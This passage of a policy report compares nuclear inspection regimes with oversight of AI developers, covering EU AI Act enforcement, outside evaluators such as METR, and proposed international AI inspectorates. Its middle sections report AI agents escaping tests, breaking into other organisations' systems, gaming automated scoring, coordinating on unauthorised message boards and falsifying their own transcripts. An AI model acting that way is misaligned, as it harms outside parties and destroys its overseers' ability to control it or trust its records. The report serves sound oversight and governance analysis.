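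The two treaties differ much more on what happens when someone refuses an inspection. Under Article 81, the Commission applies to the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The state's authorities must then ensure that the inspectors get access. When North Korea refused access in 1993, the IAEA had no such court to apply to, and no local officials were obliged to admit its inspectors.

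Under Article 82, inspectors report infringements to the Commission, which employs them, whereas IAEA reports ultimately go to a board of governments. The Commission may set the member state a deadline for ending the infringement. It must inform the Council, where the member governments sit, but does not need a vote there. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission or any member state concerned can take the matter directly to the Court.

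Article 83 lets the Commission punish the company too. The sanctions, in order of severity, are:

- a warning;
- loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board, which the Commission and the state choose together;
- loss of some or all of the company's nuclear materials.

The list does not include fines. A company's appeal to the Court suspends the sanction unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

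### The containers from Lingen

In May 1990 a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, accidentally sent enriched uranium to the United States. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990), workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels moved a pallet on 8 May to remove one box of uranium pellets, then left the pallet outside, near the store for empty containers, with three full boxes still on it. The boxes held about 147 kilograms of material, enriched to between 2.7% and 3.95%.

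Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for the company's American parent. He saw radioactivity labels on the forgotten containers, assumed the labels were out of date and replaced them with "empty" labels. An ordinary lorry took the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo plane flew it to Seattle. Staff at the parent company's plant in Richland found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any material. The German company told the Commission the next day.

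The Commission found that the company had exported nuclear material without notice and had failed to record changes in its stock. It accepted that nobody had intended this, and the annual stock check had shown a discrepancy of only about 0.1%. But the Commission considered a warning too mild, because the mistakes were serious and the uranium would have been easy to enrich further. On 1 August it placed the company under administration for four months, the longest period the treaty allows.

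The administrators could see every document, enter every office and give any instructions to managers and staff. Their job was to check the company's internal safeguards rules, amend them if necessary and supervise their use. They had no general power to run the business.

The company challenged the decision in court. It pointed out that the environment ministry of Lower Saxony, the German state where the factory is, had already ordered tighter security after a visit on 29 May. The company had also started marking emptied boxes and checking outgoing containers for radiation. It suggested that the Commission could have sent inspectors under Article 81 instead of administrators.

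The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) acknowledges that the company had received more than 350 uranium shipments since 1979 and returned the empty containers without a similar error. The judges gave more weight to the company's failure to notice that its uranium was missing until someone else told it.

The company filed its challenge on 6 October, and this suspended the sanction under Article 83. In November the Commission asked for immediate enforcement, and the Court agreed on 7 December, two weeks before the administrators' term was due to end. The company had said it did not oppose the administration continuing, so the suspension probably made little difference. A less cooperative company could have used those two months to keep the administrators out. The final judgment, the Court of Justice's *Advanced Nuclear Fuels GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1993),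 came more than two years after the administration was due to end.

The case is good evidence that the Commission can intervene inside a company, but weak evidence that Euratom inspectors can detect a problem, because the American parent found the uranium and the company reported itself. The penalty also looks harsh for a company that reported the problem within a day. If every honest report led to administration, some managers would be tempted not to report. But administration did address the cause, a set of bad procedures, and a fine might not have.

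### What the AI Act's scientific panel can start

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models, the companies that put such models on the EU market. All providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

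The Commission supervises both levels through its AI Office. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Under Article 90, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the criteria for the stricter duties. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts, which can include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative.

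The panel can issue an alert about a concrete risk without alleging that anyone broke a rule. It can therefore raise wider concerns, which inspectors in the nuclear and aviation cases could rarely do. But the risk must be specific and must affect the EU, so a general worry that AI is advancing too quickly would presumably not qualify.

An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after informing a board of member-state representatives. The panel cannot demand documents from a company, but the European Commission's *Recital 163* says there should be a way for the panel to ask the Commission to demand them. The experts may therefore need the Commission's help to collect the evidence for an alert to the Commission.

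| Step | What the panel can do | What it must leave to the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Alert (Article 90) | Gather facts and send an alert | Deciding whether to act |
| Information request (91) | Ask the Commission to demand documents | Sending the request |
| Evaluation (92) | Advise on methods | Opening an evaluation |
| Corrective measures (93) | No power to order them | Requiring changes, or restricting or withdrawing a model |
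| Fine (101) | No power to impose one | Imposing it |

The AI Office can act without an alert. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, and the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The office can also follow up on incident reports from providers.

### From a request to a fine

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how a case can escalate. An information request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, what the company has to supply and by when, and the possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The Commission can also have a model withdrawn from the market or recalled, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are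 Enough* (Soares, 2026).

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, without first proving that the model is dangerous. ICAO's rule that an unanswered question counts as "not satisfactory" has a similar effect, though it carries no fine.

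The AI Office has weaker rights to enter buildings than Euratom's inspectors. According to Mondaq, it can inspect a provider's premises when it investigates certain AI systems, such as an application built by the company that also made the underlying model. For the models themselves, Mondaq mentions only documents and evaluations. Inspecting a company's chatbot might still indirectly give officials a look at the model, by getting them into the building where engineers develop it.

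### The first four months of enforcement

Before August 2026 the Commission could see the newest models only if their developers agreed. In May OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model. But the Commission had held four or five meetings about Anthropic's Mythos model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the Commission tested Mythos only after months of delay that followed US export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The new power to evaluate models may not help much in such a case, because it puts pressure on the company when the US government may be the one refusing.

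In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's had got into the systems of three organisations. Officials said both companies had told the European Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

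The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In one set, it asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

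These requests did not give the Commission a clear account of the break-ins, so on 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She did not mention an alert from the scientific panel.

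Soares wrote in September that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty to report already applied in May, although the Commission could not yet impose fines.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the information requests.

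In the Lingen case, the Commission imposed a sanction eleven weeks after the company's first notice. More than four months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody disputed the facts at Lingen and the safeguards rules were decades old, while the AI Office was using its powers for the first time, with about 125 staff for the whole AI Act. Still, November was late to be asking for a basic count of incidents.

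### Whether the rules cover a model in testing

The break-ins happened while the companies were testing their models, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks lasts "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the law covers the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

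Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He explained that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places a product on the market.

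The Commission's reading makes sense as safety policy, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. It also has some support in the text. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires providers of high-risk models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, and a company can hardly do that if it ignores the testing phase. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar argument, under which the companies would be at fault for assessing risks poorly during internal research.

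This argument is strongest against a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which already sells advanced models in the EU and so is clearly a provider. It is weaker if the duties apply to each model separately and the model that escaped was never for sale. A company that sells nothing in the EU could argue that it is not a provider.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, some of its remedies are poorly suited to models in testing. It cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also warned that a company could say it had shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. Such a restriction would have been more relevant to the summer's break-ins than a sales ban.

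### What the EU's powers depend on

The Commission can give orders to companies because European governments gave it that authority in advance. EU law binds companies directly, and the Court of Justice can settle a dispute without the consent of the government concerned. Under Euratom, national authorities must also help carry out the Commission's decisions. Germany had to agree on who would administer the factory at Lingen, but the Commission did not need Germany's permission to impose the sanction. The IAEA and the OPCW have no comparable authority over private companies, and governments would have to create it by treaty.

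Even in the EU, governments kept some control over nuclear inspections. Article 85 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Council to agree unanimously to any change in the safeguards procedures. Article 84 excludes material that a state is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment under an operational plan, so Euratom's inspection powers do not cover France's nuclear weapons.

For AI companies based abroad, the Commission's authority depends mostly on their wish to sell in Europe. The EU is a large market, so the threat of exclusion is real, but excluding a company would also hurt its European customers. The EU official who discussed Mythos with AFP admitted that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports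 that President Trump has also accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation for its fines.

The threat hardly affects a developer that keeps its best model out of Europe. If an American company used such a model only in its own offices, the Commission would have no product to restrict. The Commission might try to fine the company if the company sold other models in the EU, but collecting a fine from a company with no European business or assets would probably require help from an American court. If the model broke into a European hospital's computer systems, the Commission would have a stronger reason to act, but no obvious way to get into the company's offices.

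## Inspection of AI developers in 2026

No international body inspects AI developers, though there are calls to create one. The European Commission can demand documents from companies that sell models in the EU. Most other outsiders who examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, do so by invitation. They work for national institutes, nonprofits and a few commercial firms.

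### Testing by national institutes

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. These gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and shared the results with the American one.

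Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes ongoing tests and credits the government testers with expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. Because CAISI and AISI are government bodies, a worrying result can reach ministers without a formal referral, though British ministers have little power over an American company.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary, so a developer could presumably withdraw. The institutes can test only the models they receive. Their position is roughly that of the IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha, who saw little beyond the declared buildings.

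In 2026 the UK learned that the US government could also cut off its access to new AI models. In September Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from other governments' testers until American authorities judged the models secure. Anthropic had also kept the latest version of its Mythos model from the British institute without explaining why, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

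The administration reversed the policy in October. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reported that The Telegraph was first to publish the news, on 11 October. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed it the next day. He was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said that a country relying on foreign technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The UK had no right to the models, so the United States broke no agreement by blocking them. The IAEA could at least cite a treaty obligation when North Korea refused its inspectors in 1993.

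### Who noticed the July break-ins

The best-known private evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Featured Research* lists six assessments between October 2025 and August 2026, four of them about Anthropic. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it access to their models and free computing credits.

Outside testing usually starts from a claim the developer has made. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about the capabilities and safeguards of the company's models, or to add evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of individual models. It examined whether the AI agents that developers used internally, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer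 largely by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

METR intends to repeat that assessment periodically. It chose the right subject, but the assessment covered February and March, so it could not detect a break-in that happened in July.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face and the public therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI had identified the attackers.

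The breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's Claude models during cybersecurity tests took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, but the faulty tests that led to them dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Neither company had to give an independent investigator access.

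OpenAI might have had earlier warning. Several of its researchers later told METR that the models involved had been creating unauthorised message boards for each other since at least May. An outside evaluator who spoke to these researchers regularly might have asked about the boards before July, but would have needed permission to follow up on behaviour that nobody had asked about.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

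METR had recently proposed that outsiders investigating such an incident examine what the agents did and why, which training had encouraged it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR thought a full investigation might take weeks or months.

On 29 July METR agreed with OpenAI on a narrower one. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers seven questions:

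1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question is fair because many of the agents had been given unintentionally impossible tasks, but the answer could also help OpenAI explain the incident.

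Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR states in its report that OpenAI made no important redactions except those noted in the text. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while a private version that METR wrote for the company had more than 100.

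METR had planned only one two-day visit. At first it had about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and eventually provided more, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. METR also interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

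To check whether the larger set was complete, METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. METR had no right to demand the additional transcripts, so if OpenAI had not invited it back, the published report would have relied on the first 285.

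### What METR was not shown

METR could not question the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves either, so they had to ask for data. Several subjects were outside the agreed scope:

- earlier incidents during training, and whether July was part of a pattern;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
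- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies;
- a later break-in, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July.

The last exclusion weakened METR's answers even to the questions it could ask. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The agents could have altered the records on 19 July, but METR could not check because it did not receive the transcripts from that period. METR thought significant tampering was unlikely because the agents had little reason to delete messages and the earlier attempts it found had failed.

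Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found this in about 7% of those it evaluated, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. In most inspections, a person would have to decide to forge the records, but OpenAI's records might have been false without any employee knowing.

The investigators could not read all this material because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that these agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. It saw no sign that they had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Using another company's model might have avoided this conflict of interest, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential data.

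### What METR concluded

About 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the automated scoring worked, so that the agents could get credit for impossible tasks, rather than at stealing the answers. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

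METR published its findings, which were unwelcome to OpenAI, just over six weeks after the attack ended. Nuclear inspectors took much longer to establish what had stood at Dair Alzour before Israel bombed it and Syria cleared the site. But METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill throughout. It stands by its conclusions, though it admits that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. An inspector with a legal right of entry could worry less about future invitations.

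One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, commenting on the online forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, with laws to compel companies if necessary. Under such laws, investigators would not depend on the developer's invitation, but they would still need people who understand the models, many of whom currently work for the developers.

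METR is also investigating Anthropic's break-ins, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access similar to employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, Reuters reported, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

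Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started work. It said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. The arrangement gives six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture.

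Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR's remit is much broader than it was at OpenAI in August, when it covered one incident and not the company's practices.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without the company's approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

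Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. They are right to be concerned, because a consultancy that criticises Anthropic's safety practices could lose much more than an evaluation contract. METR has less to lose financially, though it still needs Anthropic to give it access.

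Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, and METR has no equivalent of the IAEA Board to which it can refer findings. If METR finds a serious danger that Anthropic declines to address, its main recourse is to publish what it found.

### The redacted evidence

METR's November assessments of Anthropic show how redactions can limit publication. They began before the embedded arrangement and were separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had seen test scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff.

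METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. This makes the redactions worse, because another expert might have read the evidence differently.

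Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would show competitors how to do the same, increasing the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, though withholding the details also protects Anthropic's trade secrets. Aviation partly solves this problem by letting every government read ICAO's full safety audits while the public sees only summaries. If governments or a second group of evaluators could read METR's unredacted report, Anthropic could keep its methods from competitors without asking everyone to trust METR.

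METR also disagreed with Anthropic about one of the company's own limits. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its status under its safety policy. When IAEA inspectors report a possible violation, a board of governments decides whether it is one, whereas Anthropic makes that decision about itself.

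### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the terms and concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge, although he considers all four evaluators good choices.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on publishing what staff say |
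| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

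Apollo has the clearest published terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This resembles the IAEA's paragraph 19, which lets the Board act when inspectors cannot verify something, except that no government has to respond to Apollo.

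OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor models, depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope. The evaluators have no access to Slack, which the company uses for internal messaging, and can talk only to some employees. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator could therefore find that a model had behaved dangerously but have no remit to ask whether managers had ignored a warning about it.

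OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's July investigation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. All three criticised the new terms. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

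These are pilots, and OpenAI may expand them. It has discussed a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. But an evaluator on a six-week contract has to think about the next contract while writing its report.

### The White House accord and state laws

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic cited the accord when announcing METR's access, and OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling it. If both arrangements satisfy the accord, it sets a low minimum for auditors'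 access.

The US government has some stronger powers. The Federal Trade Commission, which can compel companies to hand over documents, has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. In October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, The Business Times reported. Trump had previously dismissed calls for binding safety requirements.

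Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This makes audits mandatory but leaves each developer to commission its own. Because a compliance audit checks a company against existing rules, the auditor may have little scope to report a danger that the rules do not mention.

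AVERI, an auditing research group led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, endorsed the Illinois bill. Its framework for audits calls for secure access to information that developers do not publish. One obstacle is that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train a model to pass. Google DeepMind took part in a pilot with AVERI in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions. Its researchers think the method will be most useful for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by governments.

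California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies but does not require outside audits. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

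Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had experimented with falsifying their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report that, and a state official would have to learn of it before raising the question.

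## Proposed international inspection bodies for AI

An international inspectorate for AI exists only as a proposal. Researchers have published several designs since 2023, some written as treaty text, and in late 2026 heads of government began to call for such a body. The researchers disagree about whether it should monitor companies, governments or computer chips. The heads of government have been much vaguer about what it would inspect and to whom it would report.

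### Three designs

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans would wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such a system, possibly for decades. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a similar moratorium, drawing on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

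The aviation-style approach goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization. This body would certify whether a state's oversight of civilian AI meets international standards, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators. It would not certify companies or individual AI projects. Other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and refuse to sell those states specialised chips. A state might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified, in which case each newly certified state would add to the pressure on uncertified ones.

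Lawfare reports that several public figures, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model for an international AI body. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) develops this idea into an International AI Agency that would write safety standards for frontier AI, monitor and inspect compliance, and help spread the technology's benefits. A separate agreement would stop states from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

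| Choice | Draft treaty | Certification of states | International AI Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Large-scale training, AI chips and some research | States' oversight of civilian AI | Frontier training runs and data centres |
| Access | Continuous at declared sites; challenge inspections elsewhere | The state's system of regulation | Remote monitoring first, inspections later |
| Trigger | Routine monitoring, or a request that the US and China both approve | Certification | Routine monitoring |
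| Finding | A violation | Certified or not | Compliance with the agency's standards |
| Addressee | An Executive Council, at first the US and China | Member states | Participating states |
| Consequence | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, possibly force | Import bans and export controls | No imports of advanced chips |

Delay benefits a state under IAEA rules, because it keeps its standing until a majority of the Board votes against it. The two certification schemes reverse this by requiring a state to earn a certificate, so a deadlock hurts the applicant.

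The effect of a chip embargo depends on whether the applicant needs foreign chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An embargo could therefore be very effective against most countries. It would be much less effective against the United States, which helps control the supply, and its effect on China would shrink as Chinese chipmakers improve.

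Belfield also addresses the common objection that AI is software, which inspectors cannot count or seal as they do uranium. He replies that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which are easy to see. This is a good answer for training but a weaker one once a model exists, because anyone who steals a copy can run it with far less hardware than training it required.

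He expected the agency to grow in five stages, beginning with tests by national institutes and ending with trial inspections of data centres. The early stages have already run into trouble. In January 2025, a new executive order revoked the American reporting rules he had hoped to build on (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). In September 2026, the US government briefly stopped developers from sharing new models with the British institute, which was supposed to be one of the agency's foundations.

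### What the draft treaty forbids

Article IV of the draft treaty limits the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an international body might ideally approve a developer's detailed argument that a system is safe, but researchers fall back on such limits because the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to specify what that argument should contain.

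The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit. People could keep using them but not train them much further.

Article V would require each member, within 120 days, to move every large cluster of AI chips into a facility that it declares to the treaty's secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body. A cluster counts as large if it exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

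Two clauses mean that inspectors do not need the kind of proof that nuclear inspectors have struggled to find. Under Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", so nobody has to prove intent. Under Article VII, if the secretariat cannot get enough assurance about what a set of chips is doing, the operator must switch them off. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's agreements also lets governments act on uncertainty, but only after the Board votes. Under Article VII, the owner loses the use of the chips immediately, unless the United States or China overrules the secretariat.

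### Who may demand an inspection

Any member of the coalition may request a challenge inspection under Article X. The Executive Council can also propose one, using the secretariat's analysis. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another member may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

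Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an inspection needs the Executive Council's approval by consensus, and the Council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model but reverse its voting rule, which requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. Under their draft, one government can stop an inspection, and the text does not require it to abstain when the site is on its own territory.

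Neither the United States nor China could therefore send treaty inspectors to a suspected site in the other country against its wishes. The draft relies on spying instead. Both governments would run their own verification programmes, and only they would be entitled to everything the secretariat learns, unfiltered.

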